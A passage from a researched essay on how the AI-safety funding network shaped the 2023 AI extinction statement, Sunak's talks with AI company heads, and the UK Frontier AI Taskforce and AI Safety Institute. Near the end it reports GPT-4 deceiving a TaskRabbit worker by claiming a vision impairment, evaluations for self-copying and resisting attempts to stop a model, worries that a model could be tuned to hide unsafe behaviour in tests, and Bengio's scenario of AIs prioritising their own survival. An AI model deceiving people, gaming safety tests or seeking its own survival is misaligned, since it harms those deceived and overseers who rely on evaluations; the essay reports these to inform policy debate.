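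Russell has the clearest prior tie. He founded a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley in 2016 with several million dollars from Open Philanthropy, and had warned about AI risk for years. Song, also at Berkeley, had co-supervised Hendrycks's doctorate, but that doesn't show who influenced whom. Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wrote a paper on international cooperation with Ó hÉigeartaigh and Whittlestone in 2020.

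Donors from the network had put money into OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic well before ChatGPT. If that funding counts as a tie, the five founders in the table's company group also had prior ties, and the total rises from three to eight. Bengio would make nine, because Open Philanthropy had paid for safety research at his institute in 2017. The number with prior ties is therefore between three and nine out of twenty, depending on how much weight one gives to an investment or a research grant.

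The sample probably understates the network's share of the whole list, since the Center advertised the people most likely to impress outsiders. The signatories further down the page include Karnofsky and two of his Open Philanthropy colleagues, as well as Toby Ord, William MacAskill, Katja Grace, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Allan Dafoe (who had moved to Google DeepMind) and Paul Christiano. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* (2022) records $1.25 million for Christiano's organisation.

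### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

The two most valuable signatories were the ones the network could least claim to have converted. One of them, Hinton, had thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but in the spring of 2023 he said publicly that he no longer believed this. He left Google to speak freely, and told CNN that he had "suddenly" realised how clever the systems were becoming. Soon afterwards he told a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI might keep people around for a while to run the power stations, "but after that, maybe not".

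Bengio moved more gradually. He signed the pause letter in March and then wrote about how an AI might turn against human interests. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) summarises four ways this might happen. A malicious person might give an AI a destructive goal, or a well-meaning person might specify a goal badly. An AI might adopt harmful intermediate goals in pursuit of a harmless one. Competition between systems might favour those that put their own survival first. Bengio recommended more safety research and a ban, for the time being, on AI systems that pursue goals in the real world. These recommendations were much more specific than anything in the statement. That July he told the US Senate that he had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could arrive within a few years or a couple of decades.

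Bengio's case complicates the claim that the network produced the list of signatories. Krueger, who studied at Bengio's institute from 2013, says he talked about the risk there at every opportunity, and Open Philanthropy later funded safety research at the institute. Although Bengio had heard the argument for years, he wasn't ready to sign before ChatGPT, and he changed his public position only when AI systems improved faster than he had expected. The earlier conversations may still have mattered, because someone who already knows an argument can accept it quickly when the evidence changes.

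The network's main contribution was to have an organisation ready when people such as Hinton and Bengio changed their minds. Within weeks of Hinton's departure from Google, the Center for AI Safety had his name at the top of a list of signatories that included the heads of three competing companies. Without the Center, Hinton would have kept giving interviews and Bengio would still have written his essays, but they and 350 others would have been much less likely to endorse the same statement on the same day.

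### What critics said, and how the organisers replied

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, thought the warning served the companies. In a tweet that Columbia Journalism Review quoted, she compared them to people who shout "Look a monster!" to distract everyone from data theft, wasted energy and biased systems. Such a warning can also work as advertising, because it implies that the companies' products are very powerful. Hendrycks said in ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that the Center had acted because the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

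Publicity may well have been one motive for some executives, but it doesn't explain why Hinton gave up his job or why Hellman, a retired cryptographer, signed. Meta had the same opportunity for publicity, but none of its leaders signed. Yann LeCun, who led its AI research, said the most common reaction among AI researchers to such prophecies was "face palming".

Other critics thought the danger too remote to deserve the attention. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he respected many of the signatories but didn't see how AI could cause extinction. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, said in the BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* that current AI was nowhere near capable enough for such disasters, and that talk of them had drawn attention away from near-term harms. Elizabeth Renieris, of Oxford's Institute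 for Ethics in AI, pointed to near-term harms such as biased automated decisions, misinformation, and the transfer of wealth from the public to a few private companies.

Hendrycks replied that societies can manage several risks at once, and that it would be reckless to ignore present harms. A week later the Center for AI Safety backed some of its critics' proposals in its newsletter. It agreed with the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, that developers should be legally liable for harm their systems cause and that people should be able to override automated decisions. It also said it hoped to build a broad coalition.

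This was a reasonable answer, but it came late. Nobody from AI Now was on the list of 31 May, and the Center's support for these policies appeared in a newsletter after worldwide coverage had focused on extinction. If the Center wanted a coalition with people who worked on present harms, it would have done better to approach them before publication, when it could still change the text.

The hardest criticism to answer is that the statement proposed no policy. DW noted that it did not specify what the risks were, how severe they might be, how to reduce them or who should do so. The signatories may not even have agreed that extinction was likely, since someone could honestly call the risk a priority either way. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, signed although he put the danger at about 2%, while other signatories thought disaster more likely than not.

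Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, signed the statement but explained two days later, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the statement as putting AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction". He concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.

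Hendrycks argued that a list of proposals would have split the signatories, and the pause letter suggests he was right. But leaving proposals out put the network at a disadvantage. Once governments accepted that AI was a global priority, they needed proposals, and the company heads already had some. The network also had useful ideas, such as CLTR's on computing power, but it had not asked its most famous supporters to endorse any of them. The statement was the network's best opportunity to make the "huge asks" that a participant in the LessWrong thread later wished it had prepared.

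### The response in Downing Street

Rishi Sunak responded almost at once, sharing the statement on Twitter and writing that the government was "looking very carefully at this" (STV News, *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*). He began by telling broadcasters about the benefits of AI, including new antibiotics and help for paralysed people. He then said people would be concerned by reports of existential risk and he wanted to reassure them. He mentioned meeting the heads of AI companies the previous week and promised to raise the subject with President Biden in Washington.

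This was a much warmer reception than the idea had received in the white paper two months earlier. Some of his advisers were using even stronger language. Matt Clifford, who was helping to set up the Taskforce, said in early June that within two years AI could be behind advances that "kill many humans", according to The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023).

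The Center for AI Safety claimed in its review of the year, *AISN #28* (2023), that the statement had "significantly affected the thinking of top leaders in the US and UK" and made extinction from AI an acceptable subject for public discussion. It cited Sunak's reply, a remark by the White House press secretary that AI's risks must come first, and a speech in which the president of the European Commission quoted the full sentence.

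These examples show that leaders noticed the statement, but not that it changed their plans. Britain had already funded the Taskforce, and Sunak had met the company heads six days before publication. The Center's newsletter also treated the mention of existential risk in an American research plan as a sign that the White House's attitude had changed, but the White House had released that plan a week before the statement. Britain announced its AI summit eight days after the statement, soon enough for the statement to have helped, though a government is unlikely to have conceived and agreed such an event in a week. The statement contained no proposal for officials to adopt, so its influence on particular decisions is almost impossible to test.

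The claim about public discussion is also only partly true. Politicians and journalists could mention extinction more easily after May 2023. But more than three years later, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) still described the subject as entering mainstream conversation, and noted that Americans had soured on AI long before that over jobs, power bills and data centres.

Sunak made the most use of the statement in October, a few days before the summit. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) called himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology before turning to its dangers. The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) reported that he quoted the whole statement and announced that Britain would set up an AI safety institute. He attributed the statement to hundreds of the world's leading AI experts, and introduced it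 by saying that humanity might lose control of AI only in the "most unlikely but extreme cases", a qualification the statement did not include.

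## The Downing Street meeting with the heads of three AI companies

Sunak discussed existential risk with AI companies before the extinction statement came out. On 24 May 2023 he met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at Downing Street. Within three weeks he had announced an international summit and a promise that the companies would give Britain access to their models. Accounts of the meeting differ over who raised the dangers. In one account, Sunak asked his visitors about a document that had not yet been published.

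### What happened in the Cabinet Room

According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak and his officials sat across the cabinet table from the three executives and some of their advisers. They talked politely about what AI could do for the British economy until Sunak surprised the visitors by turning to the risks. Two people with knowledge of the meeting said he wanted to know why the executives had signed a declaration that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war. The declaration sounds like the extinction statement, which came out six days after the meeting.

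Sunak tells the story the other way round. In a 2026 interview with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, for the Tools and Weapons podcast episode *AI's Mythos Moment*, he recalled that the three men had come to tell him that the technology was improving faster than they had expected, and that it would bring risks he would have to deal with while in office. He repeated the point about speed in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), saying that "the pace of development was surprising even to them". He didn't mention the extinction statement when he described the meeting.

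The only account from the day itself is a joint statement by Sunak and the executives, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). It lists the risks they discussed, "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". They therefore discussed existential risk before the extinction statement came out, whoever raised it. The joint statement doesn't mention any declaration, but the government is unlikely to have publicised one that its authors were still keeping private.

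Sunak may have known about the extinction statement in advance, which could explain TIME's chronology. The organisers collected signatures before publishing it, so the three executives and CLTR's two signatories may well have signed by 24 May. A draft could have reached Downing Street through the companies or through CLTR, a think tank that was in regular contact with officials. If it did, the network warned the prime minister privately before it warned the public, but nobody has described how that happened.

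The other explanation is faulty memory. TIME published its account twenty months after the meeting, and by then Sunak had publicly linked the two events. STV News reported that he mentioned the meeting on 30 May when he responded to the statement. The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation* reported that he answered a question about existential risk on 12 June, at a conference where he appeared with Hassabis. Someone who remembered all three occasions could easily have merged them.

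TIME's sources describe Sunak asking about a declaration that all three visitors had signed. The best explanation of their account is that Sunak knew about the declaration in advance, though the evidence isn't strong enough to rule out a mistake. He may instead have asked about something else, such as the plan for an international body that Altman and two colleagues had put forward that month, but only people from OpenAI signed that plan.

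TIME and Sunak disagree over who raised the risks. TIME's version, which makes Sunak look like a tough questioner, relies on anonymous sources, so readers can't tell whether they came from the government or the companies. Sunak's version makes the companies look candid, and when he gave it he was a paid adviser to Anthropic and to Microsoft, whose president was interviewing him. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025) had reviewed the Anthropic post under the rules for former ministers. Sunak also wrongly recalled that the three men had appeared together once before, at a congressional hearing. Altman had testified to the Senate that month, but without the other two. Both versions may be partly right. If Sunak asked about the risks and got alarming answers, he might remember the answers better than his question.

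The accounts also differ on the origin of the summit. Sunak said he thought about the warning overnight and told his team the next day that world leaders needed a forum of their own on AI. According to TIME, he invited the executives to the summit during the meeting. In both accounts, he had the idea before the extinction statement appeared, so its publication can't have prompted the summit. He was probably already looking for an international role, since he had raised AI at the G7 summit in Japan a few days earlier. The joint statement of 24 May also described Britain as well placed to lead international discussion of AI safety.

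### The network's ties to the three companies

Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and a former director, according to Politico's article on effective altruism and British AI policy. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, so his investment gave him no formal say in it by 2023. The more recent ties were through staff such as Allan Dafoe, the founder of GovAI, who led DeepMind's work on long-term AI strategy and governance and still chaired GovAI's advisory board.

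Open Philanthropy's $30 million for OpenAI in 2017 was a grant, although Politico described it as a start-up loan. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant of $10 million a year for three years in general support, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, also calls the payment a grant. The difference matters to the argument about capture because a lender needs the borrower to do well enough to repay the money, but OpenAI, then a non-profit, didn't have to pay anything back.

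In return, Open Philanthropy got a place on OpenAI's board for its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who was to oversee safety and governance with one other director and planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to matter more than the work its money would fund. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within about twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than organisations that only tried to reduce the risks. In line with the quiet strategy, it hoped that working closely with OpenAI would make AI safety a more respectable field and help it shape policy discussions once such AI seemed near. It also offered to improve OpenAI's connections with FHI.

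The same page discloses personal ties between Amodei, one of the three executives who met Sunak in 2023, and Karnofsky, who headed Open Philanthropy, the network's largest funder. At the time of the disclosure, Amodei was a researcher at OpenAI and a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, and he lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Paul Christiano, another OpenAI researcher and adviser, also lived there. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

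The Amodeis founded Anthropic with several colleagues. In May 2021, the company announced its first large funding round, of $124 million (Anthropic, 2021). Tallinn led the round, joined by Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research (another funder in the network) and former Google head Eric Schmidt. Sam Bankman-Fried, another of the network's donors, led the next round, of $580 million, before FTX collapsed. Anthropic's early staff had worked on GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, and on some of the best-known AI safety papers.

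### Why Sunak invited these three

The government would almost certainly have invited OpenAI and DeepMind without any of these ties. Six months after ChatGPT's release, Altman was the most obvious person for a prime minister to ask about AI. DeepMind is based in London, and The Independent described Hassabis as a government adviser on AI, so he didn't need a former investor to introduce him.

Anthropic's invitation is harder to explain. The New York Times puts the company's value at about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, far less than Google's, and few people outside the industry had heard of it. Microsoft and Meta, which had far more British customers, were not at the meeting. If Sunak's office had chosen companies by their size or importance to the economy, Anthropic would probably not have been one of the three.

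But officials who wanted to discuss the most capable systems also had a good reason to include Anthropic, because it was one of the few companies that could build models comparable to OpenAI's. Neither TIME nor Sunak mentions Tallinn, Moskovitz or Karnofsky helping to arrange the meeting. The network probably contributed earlier and less directly, through donors who helped Anthropic become important enough for governments to invite. All three executives were still getting such invitations in June 2026, when they joined the G7 leaders for lunch in France, according to Capacity's *Tech titans caution G7* (2026).

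The ties may have had more effect on what the visitors said. Executives who meet a prime minister usually ask for investment or lighter regulation, and rarely discuss whether their products might threaten humanity's existence. But Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI can't have been the origin of the company's concern about risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that OpenAI's leaders already seemed to share its values, including that concern, and it chose OpenAI partly for that reason.

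### What "early or priority access" meant

In his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) on 12 June, Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety work. He said this would help Britain build better tests and understand the opportunities and risks. TIME reports that he secured the promise at the 24 May meeting, although the joint statement from that day says only that the companies would work closely with the Taskforce.

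The companies had a lot of discretion because the promise was for "early or priority access". Early access suggests that the government could test a model before its release, but priority access could mean only a place at the front of the queue for a model that customers were already using. Sunak didn't say which models the promise covered, how long the government would have to test them, or what would happen if a test found something dangerous. A week later, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what the companies had agreed to share.

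According to TIME, a small team of officials in Downing Street had negotiated the wording with the companies but had not settled the technical details. The government then asked for the models' weights, the numbers set during training that determine a model's answers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers, retrain it and study its internal workings. A tester with a chat interface can only type questions and read the replies.

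The companies refused to hand over the weights, which were their most valuable property and which they had spent millions of dollars protecting from theft. They also feared that if they gave the weights to one government, others would demand them too, including undemocratic ones. The government soon realised that it could run the tests it wanted through a chat interface and dropped the request. Officials privately admitted that they should never have made it.

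They still had to agree how the tests would work. If testers used the companies' computers, employees could watch them and learn what the government was looking for. Some researchers worried that a company could then adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass. TIME describes the compromise:

| Issue | What the two sides settled on |
| --- | --- |
| Model weights | The companies keep them |
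| Where the models run | Testers connect to the companies' computers |
| Whether employees can watch the tests | The companies keep no logs of the tests and don't ask individual testers to identify themselves |
| Testing for classified knowledge | Testers don't enter classified information, and use harmless substitutes instead |

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the AI Safety Institute, gave an example of the substitutes. Testers can ask a model for detailed advice on experiments with a harmless virus, and if it gives good advice, it could do the same for a dangerous one. This is a sensible way to test a model's knowledge, but it can't show whether the model would refuse to help with the dangerous virus, so testers also have to try to get past its safeguards.

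By January 2025 the institute had tested sixteen models, at least three of them (Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet) before their release. For at least some models, "early access" had therefore come to mean access before release, as most people would have assumed in June 2023. But Irving said the tests couldn't rule out every risk, and that researchers could do some of the necessary experiments only inside the companies. The institute did not yet have the staff or equipment to study weights, and he said it would ask for the weights again if it needed them. The original request was probably premature, but these limits suggest it was less foolish than the officials believed.

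The bigger weakness was that no law required the companies to take part. TIME reports that officials thought it more important to stay on good terms with them than to push for more access and risk losing it all. The institute often kept its results private, citing security and intellectual property, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a company had fixed the problems the institute found. Irving admitted that a purely voluntary system made it hard to avoid depending on good relations with companies. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reports that developers still had no binding duty to share their models in September 2025.

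### The charge of regulatory capture

Economists use the term "regulatory capture" when firms steer their regulator toward their own interests. Politico's article applied the idea to Britain in September 2023, and some of the sharpest critics in it worked on AI safety themselves. Andrea Miotti of Conjecture said that part of the effective altruism movement had mixed so closely with AI companies that it had become "very subservient" to them. Luke Kemp, a research affiliate at CSER, questioned whether organisations with such close connections could be trusted as fair regulators or scholars. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute objected that the Taskforce gave priority to people from industry, who were often effective altruists as well. She also thought the term "frontier" helped the largest companies, because it implied that nobody could make policy without the firms that built frontier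 models.

Michael Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, rejected the idea that effective altruists were advancing the companies' interests. He told Politico that people inspired by the movement had been warning about AI since before the leading laboratories existed, and that many of Open Philanthropy's grantees were supporting strong regulation despite industry objections.

His first point is broadly right. FHI, for example, opened ten years before OpenAI, which is good evidence against the claim that the companies invented existential risk to advertise their products or distract regulators. His second point is about what the grantees wanted, and Kemp's objection would hold even if they were sincere. Moskovitz and Tallinn had paid for much of the network's research, and both had invested in Anthropic, which the New York Times reported in 2026 could soon be worth $900 billion. An investor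 can sincerely want strict rules and still find it hard to support a rule that would ruin the investment. Politico's mistake about the loan matters because Open Philanthropy had no such stake in OpenAI, at least not from its 2017 grant.

The companies kept their model weights and avoided legislation, but the government had already put off legislation in its March white paper, for economic reasons unrelated to the network. The companies also didn't need the network's help to keep their weights, because Britain had little legal power over American firms, wanted their investment, and couldn't test their models without their cooperation. They would have had that bargaining power even if nobody in the network had ever funded them. Officials did ask for the weights, which also suggests that the companies weren't dictating policy.

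A proposal to license the most powerful models is better evidence for the critics. In July 2023 CLTR and GovAI, together with academics and staff from DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, published a paper on regulating such models. CLTR presented it to Sunak's AI advisers in Downing Street, according to a CLTR memo that Politico saw. Licences would restrict the largest companies, but those companies could afford the lawyers and safety teams needed to obtain them, while smaller rivals might not. Readers can't easily tell whose interests shaped the paper. But Britain didn't adopt licensing, so the companies gained nothing from it.

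Later critics have accused the network of almost the opposite. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who favours very light regulation, blamed Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money" for turning Americans against AI. As evidence he cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The poll doesn't show what caused the difference, and the two countries differ in many ways besides their exposure to Open Philanthropy's grantees. Still, Sacks wants AI companies left alone, so it would be odd for him to attack a network that simply lobbied for them.

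The strongest reason for suspicion comes from events after Sunak left office. In June 2025 the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments published advice on a paid external affairs job at Anthropic for Liam Booth-Smith, who had been chief of staff in Downing Street. Sunak took posts at Anthropic and Microsoft that autumn. *Microsoft, Anthropic roles for former UK leader Sunak raise lobbying concerns* (Hersey, 2025) reported that the committee set conditions because he might otherwise give the companies an "unfair advantage". The jobs don't show that either man favoured the companies in 2023, but they do show that Anthropic, which had needed the network's donors to get started, could by 2025 hire its own advisers from the top of British government.

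## The people who built the UK taskforce and AI Safety Institute

Booth-Smith and Sunak went from Downing Street to an AI company. In 2023 most people had moved the other way, from companies and safety organisations into the British government. They joined the Foundation Model Taskforce, whose main job when ministers announced it in April was to help Britain build and use AI. By November it had become an institute that tested other people's models for dangerous abilities.

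### From building AI to testing it

Sunak and Donelan talked mostly about the economy when they announced the Taskforce on 24 April. The UK government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt ...*, promised "sovereign" national capabilities, which presumably meant that Britain would depend less on foreign companies. They planned to spend the £100 million on infrastructure and AI for public services, and expected to launch the first pilots within six months. Donelan did call the safety and reliability of AI the greatest capability Britain could develop, but her reason was that businesses and the public would then trust AI enough to use it.

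Eight weeks later, on 18 June, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* named the new chair and made safety research a key focus for the months before the summit. Ministers still wanted to build British capability, but they no longer mentioned the pilots. On 7 September Hogarth renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. His first progress report, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), explained the change by citing the risk that better AI could help people carry out cyber attacks or develop biological weapons. Even then, in a statement to Parliament, ministers described the £100 million as money to help the country "adopt the next generation of safe AI".

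The government separated the Taskforce's two jobs on 2 November 2023. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the new institute took over safety research and testing, while officials elsewhere in the department kept the work on public services and British capability. The Taskforce's researchers formed the core of the institute, and Hogarth stayed as chair. The institute was to test whether AI systems could help criminals or terrorists, how they might harm society, whether their safeguards worked, and whether people could lose control of them.

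The institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe, and took no responsibility for a company's decision to release one. The government promised to keep funding it at the Taskforce's 2024–25 rate for the rest of the decade, provided it could show it still needed the money.

In April ministers promised the original £100 million for infrastructure and procurement. The department later presented the same money as a larger investment in AI safety than any other country's. Neither announcement makes clear how much went to safety research.

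The government had already chosen safety as its subject when it appointed Hogarth as chair, although Politico credited his arrival with the new emphasis. Sunak had met the company heads in May, and the government had announced the summit eleven days before the appointment. Hogarth, who had just written a long and alarming essay about safety, surely reinforced the emphasis.

### Ian Hogarth

Hogarth studied engineering at Cambridge, co-founded the music company Songkick and became an investor. By 2023 he had backed more than 50 AI start-ups and co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. His essay for the Financial Times, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (Hogarth, 2023), came out on 13 April, eleven days before ministers announced the Taskforce.

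It began with a dinner in London that February, where Hogarth asked an AI researcher how far away AGI was and was told it was possible "from now onwards". Hogarth went home thinking about his four-year-old, and grew angry that a few private companies could make decisions affecting every life on Earth without democratic oversight. He admitted that he belonged to the community he was criticising.

Hogarth had some figures to support his alarm. In 2021 he and his co-author had found fewer than 100 people working on alignment at the main AI laboratories. They made up 2% of DeepMind's staff, about 7% of OpenAI's and 42% of Anthropic's. Hogarth, who owned shares in Anthropic, still thought it was "locked in the same race". He had also signed the pause letter.

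His main proposal was a thought experiment he called "the Island", in which experts could try to build superhuman AI only in one highly secure facility, and nobody could sell the results until the experts had proved them safe. He compared this to CERN, the European physics laboratory, where governments run the research and nobody does it for profit. He also wanted governments to regulate access to the most powerful chips before the end of 2023.

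Hogarth had wanted to take the most dangerous research away from private companies. Britain did not do this, and he ended up running a team that tested whatever models the companies agreed to share. The government evidently valued his sense of urgency and his contacts more than the policies he proposed.

It is unclear whether he counts as part of the network. His Anthropic shares are a prior tie if he bought them before ChatGPT's release, because the network's donors had financed the company. But he had invested just as readily in Helsing, a defence company, and in dozens of ordinary start-ups. By his own account, he had been concerned for years but came to feel "deep fear" only at the dinner in February 2023.

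### Advisers and officials

Matt Clifford advised ministers on setting up the Taskforce while they looked for a chair. He had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which helps people start technology companies, and he chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds risky research. Later in 2023 he became one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit and vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board. Hogarth welcomed these overlapping jobs as a sign of good coordination.

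Henry de Zoete, an entrepreneur and former ministerial adviser, worked on AI for Sunak in Downing Street. His part is harder to trace, because Hogarth doesn't mention him in his first three progress reports. De Zoete was presumably among the AI advisers who heard CLTR present its paper on licensing. He had no known tie to the network before ChatGPT.

But De Zoete had worked with Dominic Cummings on the campaign to leave the European Union. ARIA was Cummings's idea, as Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* points out, and the data team he had set up in No 10 helped provide the Taskforce's computing power. Cummings had long wanted more scientists in government and faster decisions. The Taskforce suited both his aims and the network's, so some of its supporters may have cared more about reforming the state than about existential risk.

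Ollie Ilott, the Taskforce's director, came from the civil service. He had run the prime minister's domestic private office, led the Cabinet Office's strategy team in the first year of the pandemic and worked on Brexit negotiations. Hogarth praised his "General Groves" energy, a reference to the general in charge of the Manhattan Project. Hogarth was an investor with no experience of Whitehall, and he needed someone who knew how to get decisions made there.

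Nitarshan Rajkumar had the best-documented link to AI research before ChatGPT. He had worked at Mila, Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal, according to Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar*, and was a doctoral student of David Krueger's at Cambridge. Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar paused his doctorate to join the department in April 2023 and was still its only frontier AI researcher in June. But in August 2024, UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* reported that he was leaving after two years as an adviser to the department and its predecessor. He therefore probably started in the summer of 2022, some months before ChatGPT, and went full-time in April 2023.

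Rajkumar said that he had spent those years creating the institute, the summit and a national supercomputing programme. When he left, Clifford wrote that few deserved more credit for Britain's progress. People often exaggerate when a colleague leaves, but Hogarth had praised him in similar terms a year earlier. The quiet strategy was meant to ensure that a researcher who understood the argument was already in government when ministers became interested, and Rajkumar is the clearest example. However, according to Hogarth, Michelle Donelan recruited him, so the initiative may have come from her and not from the network.

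### Counting the ties

The names in Hogarth's first three progress reports can be used to check how much of the project came from the network. The second, also called *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), came out on 30 October, and the third, *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024), the following February. Together they name seven members of the advisory board, six people in senior research roles and 14 partner organisations, 27 in all. The count leaves out Hogarth, Ilott and Rajkumar.

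"Prior tie" means the same as in the count of signatories to the extinction statement. A person has an AI company background if they worked for, or closely with, a company that builds AI. A partner has one if it is a business that builds or tests AI. The last category covers the civil service, defence, intelligence, cyber security and biosecurity.

| Name | Prior tie | AI company | Civil service or security | Main reason |
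| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Advisers** | | | | |
| Yoshua Bengio | Doubtful | Doubtful | No | Open Philanthropy and Google both funded his institute |
| Paul Christiano | Yes | Yes | No | Advised Open Philanthropy and worked at OpenAI |
| Matt Collins | No | No | Yes | Deputy national security adviser |
| Anne Keast-Butler | No | No | Yes | Director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency |
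| Alex van Someren | No | No | Yes | Chief scientific adviser for national security |
| Helen Stokes-Lampard | No | No | No | Family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges |
| Matt Clifford | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | DeepMind's founders invested in his firm; he chaired ARIA |
| **Research roles** | | | | |
| Yarin Gal | Doubtful | No | No | Oxford academic who wrote a paper on Covid-19 with FHI staff |
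| David Krueger | Yes | No | No | Helped Mila obtain an Open Philanthropy grant |
| Jade Leung | Yes | Yes | No | Worked on AI governance at FHI and then at OpenAI |
| Rumman Chowdhury | No | Doubtful | No | Led Twitter's team on AI ethics |
| Geoffrey Irving | Yes | Yes | No | Worked at Google, OpenAI and DeepMind; wrote safety research with Christiano |
| Chris Summerfield | No | Yes | No | Oxford professor who worked with DeepMind from its early days |
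| **Partners** | | | | |
| ARC Evals | Yes | No | No | Part of Christiano's Alignment Research Center |
| Redwood Research | Yes | No | No | Open Philanthropy had funded it since 2021 |
| Center for AI Safety | Yes | No | No | Open Philanthropy and FTX funded it |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Yes | No | No | Started with money from FTX's fund |
| RAND | Doubtful | No | Yes | Long-established defence research institute |
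| Trail of Bits | No | Doubtful | Yes | Cyber security firm; a former OpenAI researcher led its work for the Taskforce |
| Advai | No | Yes | No | Firm that tests AI systems |
| Faculty | No | Yes | No | London AI company |
| Gryphon Scientific | No | No | Yes | Biosecurity consultancy |
| Apollo Research | Doubtful | No | No | Safety organisation founded in 2023 |
| OpenMined | No | No | No | Non-profit that builds tools for sharing data safely |
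| Fuzzy Labs | No | Yes | No | AI engineering firm |
| Pattern Labs | No | Yes | Yes | AI security firm |
| FutureHouse | No | Doubtful | No | Non-profit that builds AI for science |

Eight of the 27 had a clear prior tie, eight had a clear AI company background and seven came from the civil service or security. Including every doubtful case raises the totals to 12, 13 and 8. Christiano, Leung, Irving and Pattern Labs each clearly belong to two categories. Stokes-Lampard and OpenMined belong to none, and six others have only doubtful connections.

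Irving's tie might surprise people who think of him as a company researcher. In a 2018 paper with Christiano and Dario Amodei, he set out his best-known idea, which is to make an AI system safer by having two systems argue in front of a human judge. Bengio's connections are weaker because the grants went to a very large institute rather than to him. Gal's paper with FHI staff was unrelated to AI risk.

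The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* reports that RAND received $25 million from Open Philanthropy, but most of that money seems to have arrived after ChatGPT's release. Apollo didn't exist before November 2022, though its founders already had ties to the network. Checking the career of every founder and manager would probably reveal more ties. The institute had more than 20 partners by February 2024, so at least seven are missing.

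The Taskforce relied most on the network at the beginning, and found other help once it had some time to look. Six of the 15 names in the September report had a clear prior tie, compared with two of the 12 that Hogarth added later. The change was sharper among partners, where four of the first six had a clear tie but none of the next eight did.

The network's members were also concentrated in technical work. Christiano was the only adviser with a clear tie to the network, and he served alongside the head of GCHQ and two other senior security officials. The three officials had direct access to state secrets and staff, which Open Philanthropy grants could not have provided.

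### Why hiring was so fast

Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. In June 2023 the total was three, all Rajkumar's. It passed 50 in early September and reached 150 by the end of October. By January 2024 it was 168, and the institute soon announced that it had 23 technical researchers, or about seven years of experience each.

The measure is simple and hard to fake, and Hogarth kept publishing it after growth had slowed. But he didn't define frontier experience, so a year spent making models more powerful may count as much as a year spent testing them. The total doesn't show how many people worked part-time, as Gal did while keeping his post at Oxford. It also leaves out civil servants, and experts in biology or security who had never worked on AI. Most importantly, it doesn't show how many researchers came from the companies whose models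 they would be testing.

Hogarth said his hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join the government. Companies paid far more and offered prestige and the chance to learn from the best people in the field. Leung took a big pay cut when she left OpenAI in October 2023, as Perrigo reported in *Jade Leung* (2024). She told him that a public body should make decisions about AI systems, and that this body had to be outside the organisations that develop them. She became the institute's chief technology officer and took charge of its tests.

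The Taskforce grew so quickly partly because a small group outside the companies already knew how to test AI models for dangerous abilities. ARC Evals had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, looking for signs that a model could copy itself, obtain resources and adapt to attempts to stop it. Hogarth's essay describes one test in which GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs website, to solve a puzzle designed to keep out computer programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

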